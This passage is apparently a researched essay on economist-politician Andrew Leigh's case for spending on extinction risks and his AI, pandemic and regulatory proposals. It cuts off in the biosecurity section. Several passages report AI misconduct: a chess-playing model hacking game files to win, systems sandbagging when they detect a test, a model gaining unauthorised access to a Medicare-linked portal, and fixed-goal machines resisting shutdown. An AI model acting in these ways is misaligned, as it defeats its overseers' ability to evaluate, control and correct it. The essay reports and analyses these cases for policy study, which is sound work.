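# Andrew Leigh's policy proposals for reducing catastrophic and existential risks

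## Why Leigh thinks governments spend too little on preventing extinction

Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and Labor politician, argues that governments spend far too little on reducing existential risk, meaning any risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its long-term prospects. He holds a doctorate in public policy from Harvard and was a professor of economics at the Australian National University before he entered the House of Representatives in 2010. He is now an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio. In 2021, when Labor was in opposition, he published *What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics*, a book for general readers. On 21 May 2026 he gave the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, where he made his argument in economic terms. The Australian Treasury published the lecture as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

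In an article for the Lowy Institute, *What's the worst that could happen?*, Leigh recalled that he had marched against nuclear weapons as a teenager and campaigned on climate change as an adult, but that when he entered parliament, he was thinking about people's quality of life and hardly at all about extinction. He changed his mind because of estimates of how likely extinction is.

### How large the risk is

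Leigh takes his numbers from *The Precipice* (2020), in which Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord thought the largest risk was artificial intelligence that pursues goals people do not share, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. His total also includes other dangers, some of which nobody has thought of yet.

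Estimates of extinction risk are expert judgements that can't be checked against a record of past extinctions. When the physicist Sean Carroll asked on the podcast *Mindscape* where a figure like one in six could come from, Leigh called such numbers "heavily back of the envelope" and said the margins of error were huge. He uses them only for the order of magnitude, which he puts nearer to one in ten than to one in 100,000.

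In the Lowy Institute article, Leigh compares a one-in-six risk of extinction per century to humanity playing Russian roulette once every hundred years. The chance of surviving ten rounds is (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent, so he gives five-in-six odds that humans never reach the year 3000. In the book, he compares the risk with everyday ones. Spread evenly over the century, one in six is about 1 in 600 a year, while an American's chance of dying in a car crash is around 1 in 9,000 a year. By this estimate, an American is about 15 times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash in a given year.

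One reviewer of the book objected that the risk is not spread evenly over time. The reviewer argued that the danger from AI was far below 1 in 1,000 for the year after the book came out, and would grow as the systems became more powerful, until people either controlled it or succumbed to it. Comparing extinction risk with the risk from car crashes over the next year is therefore misleading, and the better comparison is between extinction risk over a century and car crash risk over a lifetime. The objection is right about the comparison but does less to weaken Leigh's conclusion, because Ord's estimate of the total risk over the century is unchanged, and a small but growing danger is a reason to fund protection early.

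### What the survival term does

Economists have long studied depressions, wars and pandemics. In all of them output falls and later recovers. Leigh's first claim in the Giblin Lecture is that extinction has a different structure, and he shows it by adding one term to the standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt, taken from now to the indefinite future.

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is the discount rate (how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay), and E means expected value. The new term, S_t, equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A war lowers c_t for some years, but extinction removes the wellbeing of all later years from the sum.

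The weight given to future lives depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ. Leigh notes that much of economics uses 3 to 5 per cent a year, which he accepts for streams of income but thinks absurd for lives. At 5 per cent, 500 years of discounting shrinks a benefit by a factor of 1.05^500, about 39 billion, so one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now. By the same calculation, Christopher Columbus was worth more than everyone now living. At 3 per cent, one present life still equals about 2.6 million lives in 500 years, and at 1 per cent about 145. Talking to Carroll, Leigh used the philosopher William MacAskill's word "presentism" for giving later people less moral weight, and likened this prejudice to racism and sexism.

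The choice of ρ matters as much as any estimate of the danger. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a steady hazard rate, the yearly chance that the catastrophe happens, has the same effect in the formula as adding that rate to ρ. Ord's one in six amounts to a hazard rate of roughly 0.18 per cent a year. Removing that hazard raises the value of a constant stream of wellbeing by less than 4 per cent if ρ is 5 per cent, but nearly doubles it if ρ is 0.2 per cent.

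### Dangerous capability and defensive capacity

Leigh's second claim is that modern economies are better at producing dangers than protection from them. He writes the probability of extinction as a function of two stocks, p(A, D). The probability rises with A, dangerous capability, which is the technology and knowledge that could cause extinction. It falls with D, defensive capacity, which consists of safeguards, monitoring, research and institutions. Mitigation effort, M, can hold back A or build up D. Leigh argues that people buy too little mitigation because its marginal benefit to society exceeds its marginal benefit to whoever pays for it, or MSB(M) > MPB(M).

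The model is a qualitative way of sorting the problem. Leigh proposes no unit for A or D and does not estimate how fast either grows. He concedes that many projects raise both, since modelling that improves vaccine design can also improve pathogen design. A government cannot use the model to decide whether to fund such projects.

Leigh gives five causes for the gap between the social and private benefits of preventing extinction. One is that most people with a stake in humanity's survival have not been born yet. They cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, and no market measures what they would pay to be born into a functioning world. Their interests affect government budgets only if people alive today care about them.

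Countries also have an incentive to let others pay for prevention. Human survival is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that didn't pay for it. If Australia pays for safer laboratories, its taxpayers bear the whole cost, but about 299 of every 300 people protected live elsewhere. Leigh sees this as the same obstacle that has slowed climate and nuclear negotiations.

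The third cause is that markets and states reward new capabilities more than safeguards. A company that builds a more capable AI model profits from it, and a government may gain a strategic edge, but much of the benefit of a good safeguard goes to the developer's rivals and to later generations. "We are often better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe," Leigh says. This implies that he objects to the mix of innovation rather than to innovation in general.

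Leigh's next reason is uncertainty. Insurers know that the annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, and fire services can plan around it. Nobody has data like that for extinction, so the official estimate may be too low. There is also what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, where no one can specify the probabilities at all. A century ago nobody worried about nuclear weapons or rogue superintelligence, and Leigh expects that some of the gravest future dangers are also still unidentified. Estimates can be too high as well, and he offers no evidence that they tend to be too low. His better argument is that an overestimate wastes money, but nobody would be left to correct a fatal underestimate.

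Finally, prevention pays politicians badly. A government that succeeds has only the absence of a disaster to show voters, and a single voter gains almost nothing from studying the subject. Leigh points to COVID-19. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all given warning, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity. His own favourite counterexample is asteroids. As he told Carroll, governments in most countries have backed the tracking of near-Earth objects with little party conflict, though he puts the chance of a catastrophic impact this century at about one in a million. Prevention can evidently win money when the threat is easy to picture, which suggests that attention is scarcer than political will. (Leigh also blames populism for shortening politicians' horizons, an argument that belongs with his proposals for reforming elections.)

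### How much spending the argument supports

Leigh cites Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, for an estimate of how much to spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safer road is worth its price. If people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied value of one life is $10,000 × 1,000, or $10 million, which is about what US agencies use. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that time gives 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

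People would pay that much only for something that worked, so Jones adds a term for effectiveness. In the model, the share of income worth spending (strictly, the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption) is the product of three numbers. The first is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent; Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value. The second is the risk itself, 1 per cent. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

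The full model gives larger figures. The baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years, at most half of which spending could remove, and the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year of the decade. If the risk is assumed to be half as large, the figure falls to 8.3 per cent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across the simulations, and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them. None of these figures counts future generations. Leigh cites both the 1 per cent and the "above 8 per cent", but he attributes the second to Jones's baseline when it is the average of the simulations, and so understates the baseline result. He also omits that the best amount to spend was zero in 33 per cent of the simulations.

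Those zeros come from runs where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, which matters for the other risks on Leigh's list. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 per century, which is 1 per cent per decade if spread evenly, the same as Jones's baseline. His estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, or a third of a per cent per decade. With every other value unchanged, Jones's equation then gives optimal spending of a little under 4 per cent of GDP. Nuclear war and climate change, at 1 in 1,000 per century, are far below the level at which the equation gives any spending at all. The extinction argument adds little to the excellent reasons for preventing a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions and leaves survivors. Those reasons concern catastrophic risk, which is harm on a civilisational scale whether or not recovery is possible.

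Jones's figures also assume that every country pays. Australia produces roughly a sixtieth of world output. If it acted alone and counted only its own citizens' lives, it would reduce the risk by about a sixtieth as much, and the 1.8 per cent would fall to about 0.03 per cent. That drop illustrates Leigh's second cause. The large numbers in the literature support an agreement between countries, but they give any one treasury only a weak reason to move first.

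Growiec and Prettner arrive at still higher sums. They calculate that a hypothetical planner acting for all humanity would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of extinction at the moment AI takes over decision-making. Even for risks of around 1 per cent, the planner would give up at least a tenth. They compare this with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has grown since, but it remains far below even 1 per cent of world output, which is more than $1 trillion.

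### Whether growth makes people safer

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. If AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the answer depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, the planner would accept up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. At θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 per cent. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so vast wealth adds little to lives already close to it.

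How close they already are is an assumption. The published results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, the level at which life in the model is worth no more than death. If present consumption is instead 50 times subsistence, the same formulas allow a risk of about 9 per cent. Leigh reports the cautious conclusion that, in some versions of the model, the planner would rather not build the technology. He compares such a technology to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the precision of the 0.28 per cent figure is not reliable.

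In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that halting technological progress isn't perfectly safe once a risky technology exists, although much of the literature treats it as if it were. Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year until someone invents a reliable defence. The total risk is about 9.5 per cent if the defence takes 100 years, but 4.9 per cent if faster progress brings it in 50. Richer societies will also give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise and then fall as incomes grow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

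Hurrying reduces danger that builds up over time, but it does not reduce the total where each new invention brings its own one-off danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) credits Trammell and Aschenbrenner with distinguishing the two. Leigh reads their paper as saying that growth can raise or lower risk depending on how it affects protection, which fits his A and D. He does not discuss the paper's less convenient implication that restraining A also takes time, during which people still live with existing dangers. A slowdown therefore has to produce enough extra D to offset the danger people face in the meantime, and the lecture does not show how a government would know that it had.

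### Unknown probabilities and unborn people

Leigh admits in the Giblin Lecture that Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities, makes expected-value reasoning harder to apply. Multiplying unknown probabilities by the value of a life may only look rigorous. Leigh still uses the method because without it there would be no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. He adds that a modest probability is enough when the loss is total.

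That defence holds only if the estimates are right to within an order of magnitude, since lowering the assumed risk in Jones's model from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the best level of spending from 15.8 per cent of GDP to nothing. A government could therefore accept Leigh's reasoning and still spend nothing if it thought the danger was ten times smaller than he does. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction range from about zero to almost 100 per cent. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, without examining its incentives to harm or help them.

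Carroll also suggested that people ten years from now may easily solve problems that look hard today. Leigh replied that this may be a good reason to act differently now, but not a reason to value future people less.

Leigh has a stronger case that his argument does not depend on future people. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he separates the total view, on which additional happy lives make the world better, from person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On a strict person-affecting view, people who never come to exist lose nothing. Jones's figures still hold on that view because they count only the living. Adding one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. Of Leigh's five causes, only the first, the absence of the unborn from politics and markets, no longer applies. Leigh leans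 towards the total view, saying it is "hard to believe" that further lives worth living have no moral value.

Leigh acknowledges that animals complicate the total view. Wild vertebrates may outnumber humans by 1,000 to 1 or more, and he cites the philosopher Gary O'Brien's argument that most of them may experience more suffering than wellbeing. By that argument, human survival matters to these animals mainly because future humans might reduce their suffering.

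Leigh does not propose a budget for prevention. He likes to compare it with home insurance, on which a household spends a very small share of its income. When Carroll asked whether there was a rule for how much a government should spend on such risks, Leigh said economists would love one but policy is not made that way. The Giblin Lecture ends with five priorities but gives no dollar figure for any of them. In it, Leigh does not adopt Jones's 1 per cent as a target or announce any government spending. For Australia, 1 per cent of GDP would be somewhat under A$30 billion a year.

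## Leigh's proposals for artificial intelligence

Following Ord, Leigh ranks AI as the largest of the risks, and he has made two sets of proposals for it. The first set, in his 2021 book, is mostly about how to design a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. The second, in his 2026 Giblin Lecture, is about what developers and governments should do while AI systems are still improving. Leigh became a minister between the book and the lecture. His government planned binding rules for AI, dropped them, and announced different ones in November 2026.

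### The 2021 proposals

Both sets start from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. In an interview about the book with Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Leigh said that simple goals such as maximising human happiness "could easily go wrong". He preferred programming principles that require machines to be observant, humble and altruistic. The idea comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who set it out in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell's machine is altruistic because its only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It is humble because it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and observant because it learns about them from what people do.

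Humility is meant to keep the machine under control. Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for a person who knows what they want, that person will allow a good action and switch the machine off to prevent a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The machine therefore does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

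The machine has less reason to defer as it grows more confident and as people make more mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting as long as e is below 40 per cent. A machine that is 90 per cent sure gets 8 from acting and 9 − 10e from waiting, so it will defer only to somebody who errs less than one time in ten. A superintelligence would often be at least that sure, and it might be wrong. Another problem is that nobody knows how to guarantee Russell's kind of uncertainty in a modern AI model. Developers train the model on text and then on feedback, rather than writing down its goals as a formula with room for doubt. Leigh thought the principles made more sense than trying to encode every human value, and they probably do, but they don't include a method for building such a machine.

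Leigh also feared a "global arms race" in which countries discarded safety to be first. He wrote that reducing the risk would take "more global cooperation, not less". He contrasted France and Canada, which backed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, with the United States, which thought that approach too cautious. He took some hope from the values statements that organisations were adopting, which commonly included avoiding weapons that kill autonomously and putting collaboration ahead of competition. Some also adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Leigh took this to mean that whoever built superintelligence first would share it immediately, and he thought nobody should hold a 20-year patent on it.

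Immediate sharing would stop one country from keeping superintelligence to itself, but it would also give every government and terrorist group a system that might help design weapons. Statements of values are also voluntary, so a developer winning the race could abandon its promise once the promise began to matter.

### Limiting recursive self-improvement

In the Giblin Lecture, Leigh kept the idea of humble machines but did not repeat the idea of sharing them. His first measure, which was new, was to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In 2021 he had called a self-improving superintelligence "unstoppable", but by 2026 he was worried about the stage before that, when the leading developer might pull ahead so quickly that outside scrutiny stopped working. According to the Australian Treasury's text, he thinks measures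 that slow this feedback loop or scrutinise it more heavily could have high value, even if they modestly delay new capabilities. He does not say what the measures would be.

As evidence of the danger, Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave about even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines reaching human level. Zac de Silva was more cautious in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, his report on the lecture for the news agency AAP, calling recursive self-improvement a "so-far theoretical" concept.

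That description was out of date before the end of the year. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. AI that helps human researchers is still some way from AI that designs its successors alone, but the feedback loop Leigh wants to limit has already started.

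To enforce a limit, a regulator would need something to measure, and the obvious measures all have problems. Measuring the computing power used in training would miss better algorithms, which AI researchers might discover. The regulator could measure the share of code that AI writes, but a laboratory may automate most of its programming without changing who chooses the experiments. The rate at which models improve is closest to the actual danger, but it depends on the choice of tests, and the regulator learns it only after the improvement has happened. METR also needed internal data that Anthropic agreed to share, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Leigh's softer option, heavier scrutiny, would not require agreement on a number, but it would still require a legal right to inspect the laboratories.

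Australia can secure little of that right on its own. In a radio interview published as Leigh (2026), *Transcript*, Leigh described frontier models, the most capable ones, as "largely the preserve of the United States and China". Those two governments could impose a limit directly, but each has reason to worry that the other would not. This is the free-rider problem again, except that the country that didn't impose a limit could also gain a strategic advantage.

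### Wise AI

Leigh's second measure is "wise AI", a term from the psychologist Samuel Johnson and colleagues. They want developers to give AI systems metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A system with this ability would recognise its own uncertainty, weigh other perspectives and adjust to context. Leigh says current systems are "forceful where they should be tentative". He argues that a wiser system would balance several goals and act modestly, so it would be less likely to cause destruction by single-mindedly pursuing a badly specified goal.

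Russell's machine defers because its objective gives it a reason to, whereas wise AI depends on habits of thought that a system could apply to any objective, including a bad one. In his speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, described a case that suggests this risk. Researchers told AI models to beat one of the world's strongest chess engines. One model, in a losing position, reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. It had reflected on its instructions, found an ambiguity and used it to cheat. Better self-monitoring would probably also make systems more capable, which in Leigh's terms raises dangerous capability along with defensive capacity. Wise AI looks more like a useful aim within alignment research than a substitute for it.

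### Research, testing and monitoring

The other measures in the lecture are more familiar. Alignment researchers look for training methods that give a system the goals its designers intended. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does, which could expose a hidden aim. Before release, evaluators test for dangerous abilities and "red teams" try to provoke misbehaviour. Monitoring after release may catch what they missed. Leigh also wants institutions willing to slow deployment when warning signs appear. He concedes that none of these measures is likely to be enough on its own.

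He is right to be modest about it. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20 per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a typical AI system's decisions. Tests can also fail. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall (2026) notes experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed.

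Testing before release also comes too late to address Leigh's first concern, because a developer can use a model to work on its successor for months without releasing it. A rule against dangerous self-improvement would have to cover laboratories' internal work.

### The network of safety institutes

Leigh expects international cooperation to come through shared norms, transparency and joint technical work, and he does not propose a treaty to bind AI developers. His main example is the international network of AI safety institutes, which collaborate on research, testing and guidance. He lists ten members: the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and Australia. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety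 priorities*. Leigh thinks a country of Australia's size will have more influence if it excels in one narrow field, such as cyber security, biosecurity, autonomy or evaluation. Ten specialised institutes that pool their methods can cover more between them than ten small generalist ones.

Australia announced its own AI safety institute in November 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* describes its job as evaluating new capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action. Charlton reported that by July 2026 the institute was testing frontier models and had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts. One of its projects, with a research organisation called the Gradient Institute, comes close to the specialisation Leigh had in mind. It studied how failures can spread among many interacting AI agents even when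 no single organisation has done anything wrong.

The institute's budget is A$29.4 million over four years, according to Weatherall, or about A$7 million a year. Singapore's institute receives around A$11 million a year, and the United Kingdom allocated about A$460 million to its institute in the 2025 spending review. One per cent of Australian GDP, the share Leigh cites from Jones, would be roughly 4,000 times the Australian institute's annual budget. Specialising is a sensible response to such a small budget. But it does not give the network authority over any developer, and the members Leigh lists do not include China, one of the two countries that build most frontier models.

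### Who controls the machine, and what it values

Leigh takes seriously the danger that could remain even if alignment succeeds. A government or company with AI far beyond human level might gain such a large advantage that competition, diplomacy and political correction "cease to work". A perfectly obedient machine would make this worse by multiplying the power of whoever gave the orders. Leigh borrows an analogy from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. If a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in 2027, each able to act ten times as fast as other people, most security agencies would treat it as a grave threat even if it did nothing hostile.

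Concentrated power is also a competition problem, and competition is one of Leigh's portfolios. In a 2023 speech at the McKell Institute, a think tank in Sydney, he listed five reasons why a few firms might come to dominate AI: costly chips, private data, network effects, scarce talent, and firms that open their systems to outside developers and later close them. He returned to the list in a June 2026 speech, which the Australian Treasury published as *Competition policy for invisible agents*. He fears that AI, like internet search, will go from a crowded field to a single dominant firm.

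Leigh's aims of spreading power and making AI safer conflict here. More competing firms would spread power, but close rivals have stronger reasons to race, and Leigh argues that racing is why safety loses out. A cap on self-improvement could protect the firms already in front, and Leigh warned in June that a rule "written in the name of safety" can benefit incumbents. He doesn't explain how to balance these aims in either the lecture or the June speech.

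In *What Should AI Love?*, a speech to the National Press Club in Canberra in October 2026, Leigh (2026) said that there is "no value-free objective function" for a machine meant to help people live. When goals conflict, somebody has to decide which comes first. He wants systems that enlarge human agency, foster genuine connection with other people and encourage deep thought, rather than systems that maximise attention and dependence. His evidence included an Australian survey in which 23 per cent of Gen Z respondents said they would sometimes rather stay home talking to a chatbot than go out with friends. The speech was mainly about loneliness and wellbeing, and mentioned extinction in only one sentence. But it makes the alignment question more precise, because "what people want" can mean either what holds their attention tonight or what they would choose on reflection. Leigh did not say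 who should decide. At present the companies do, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

### What others ask for

Ord's recommendations in *The Precipice* are the closest to Leigh's. Ord asked for international collaboration on AI safety, work on how to govern advanced AI, and technical research on alignment and on safeguards such as secure containment. Leigh's 2026 list contains mostly similar proposals and adds the limit on self-improvement.

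Amodei proposed specific numbers and legal powers for that limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for legislation requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Leigh's proposal lacks a concrete rule like this waiting period, which an inspector could check more easily than a rate of progress. However, even 90 days is shorter than one doubling of METR's measure of AI agents' abilities. Leigh told the Press Club that this measure had doubled roughly every seven months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that the doubling time had fallen to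 about 3.6 months.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international ban on developing superintelligence, with the most powerful chips gathered in places that inspectors can monitor. They suggest that it should be illegal to possess more than about eight top-end 2024 chips without monitoring, and that states should be ready to use force to uphold the ban. Leigh cites the book for its argument about misalignment but does not discuss the proposed ban.

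The disagreement depends on whether researchers can find and fix misalignment while building ever stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure will be the last, so tests on weaker models can't establish that the decisive one is safe. If they are right, Leigh's measures only delay the disaster, but if alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, a halt gives up enormous benefits for little in return. Leigh's position is between these two views, though one of his favourite comparisons is more radical than his policy. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), he said that a typical AI researcher puts the chance of superintelligence ending the world at about 5 per cent, and that he would not board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. Applied to AI, that reasoning supports halting development until the danger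 has been fixed. Leigh asks instead for better engineering and "guardrails", and he names no level of risk at which development should stop.

### The government's record

Ed Husic, industry minister until 2025, planned a standalone AI act. The Guardian's *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI* (August 2025) contrasted that plan with the views of Leigh, whom it described as an advocate of a "low-intervention approach". The same month, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, called for AI laws to be "a last resort", and Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) reported a split among Labor members. The government later confirmed that it would rely on existing legal frameworks, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms*. In his report on the Giblin Lecture,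 de Silva recalled that the government had dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails and that Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who favoured a light touch.

Leigh's own statements give some support to the reporters' phrase "light touch". In September 2025 he wrote in *AI helping shape a better future* (The Canberra Times, 2025) that people often describe AI in "apocalyptic tones", and he offered a "less dramatic" view, though he was writing about jobs. A month later, he said in a release from the Australian Treasury (2025) that AI should not feel like "the wild west" and that consumer law was strong enough to cover it with "only minor tweaks". Two weeks after the Giblin Lecture, he said in *Interview with Alex Thomas, Weekend First Edition, Sky News* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that businesses were embracing AI "but they could do it more".

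Leigh set out his AI proposals most fully in a June 2026 speech on "invisible agents", AI systems that shop, set prices or negotiate for someone. He proposed four tests: an agent that claims to serve a user should disclose who pays it, rivals should be able to reach customers on fair terms, regulators should be able to check how agents behave, and firms should answer for the agents they deploy. He wanted governments to use existing laws where they fit and to strengthen them "where gaps are clear". These obligations are more than "light touch" regulation, but none is aimed at preventing extinction.

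The government took a firmer position on AI during 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the lecture. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up an Office of AI and promised national standards. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* shows that the standards dealt mostly with copyright and with data centres' use of electricity and water. In September Albanese joined more than 20 leaders in calling for greater oversight of AI, as The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reported. The same month, the government commissioned a rapid review in response to OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

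On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator. Frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Lexie White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks. The standards would cover every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Access to the Australian market therefore gives the government real but modest leverage, since a company could decide that a market of that size was not worth the trouble. The plan still needs legislation.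 It includes much of the testing and monitoring on Leigh's list, but the government has announced no limit on recursive self-improvement.

### Whether Leigh's positions conflict

The case that they do begins with Leigh's own argument for acting early, which is that nobody can learn from an extinction. Under consumer law, somebody suffers harm, a regulator or court responds, and then firms adjust. A government that waits until "gaps are clear" will be too late for the danger he ranks highest. The mandatory guardrails that the government proposed in 2024 and later dropped would also have served some of his aims, since they covered advanced general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses and included testing and monitoring.

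In Leigh's defence, a shopping agent that takes secret commissions and a superintelligence that escapes control are different problems. Existing law can handle the first, and heavy rules for problems like it would burden small firms without making anyone safer from the second. Charlton makes the same distinction between everyday harms, which he leaves to existing regulators, and frontier risks, on which he says governments must act before the evidence is complete. Leigh's portfolio covers consumer and competition law, so his official speeches focus on those. Ministers also defend collective decisions in public, even if they argued against them in private.

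The defence is logically sound, because a government can regulate most uses of AI lightly and frontier development strictly. The November plan would move Australia towards that. But this approach works only if someone does regulate frontier development strictly. When Leigh gave the Giblin Lecture, Australia had an institute that could test frontier models but not regulate them. It had no law aimed at the risk he was describing, and he did not call for one in the lecture.

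## Leigh's proposals for pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change

Leigh ranks engineered pandemics second to AI, and his proposals for them are more concrete than those for AI. In the Giblin Lecture he points out that a natural pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread, but that people who design pathogens need not accept that limit. He worries about laboratory accidents, secret state weapons programmes, and attacks by terrorists or apocalyptic cults. His measures against nuclear war and climate change come mostly from the 2021 book.

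### The record of biological attacks

Biological terrorism has killed few people so far. Leigh cites the researchers Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, who found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five of the nine. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh caused 751 of the injuries in 1984 by contaminating salad bars in Oregon with salmonella.

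The number of biological attacks depends on how an attack is defined. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a list of 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents, with only six deaths in total.

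Leigh argues that the danger warrants government spending despite this record, because terrorists kept trying for decades with whatever tools they had and "capability has been the binding constraint". His best example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons to cause extinction. A graduate-trained virologist started its weapons programme, according to the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). The cult had the intent, the money and some of the training, but its biological attacks still failed. Leigh thinks AI may now be loosening the constraint, because language models make specialist knowledge easier to obtain and biological design tools simplify the engineering.

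His reply explains Aum Shinrikyo better than it explains the rest of the list. The Rajneeshees wanted to keep voters at home during a county election, and better technology would not have turned their plot into a pandemic. The low death toll therefore partly reflects limited aims. But Leigh's argument requires only a few people who want mass death and could cause it. The record also leaves out attacks by states. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a Japanese attack in China during the Second World War that started an outbreak and killed an estimated 30,000 people.

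### What prevention is worth

Leigh relies on Millett and Snyder-Beattie for the argument that prevention is good value. They priced a century of better health systems worldwide at $250 billion. They assumed that this would reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons by only 1 per cent, since an attacker would probably design such a pathogen to defeat medical treatment. If extinction would cost 10^16 future years of life, the cost of each life-year saved is

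$250 billion ÷ (chance of extinction this century × 10^16 × 1%).

The chance of extinction is the weak point in the calculation, so they estimated it in three ways. The median participant in an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford put the risk from engineered pandemics at 2 per cent by 2100, which gives a cost of about 12 cents per life-year. Published estimates of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens give a cost of $31 to $1,600 per life-year.

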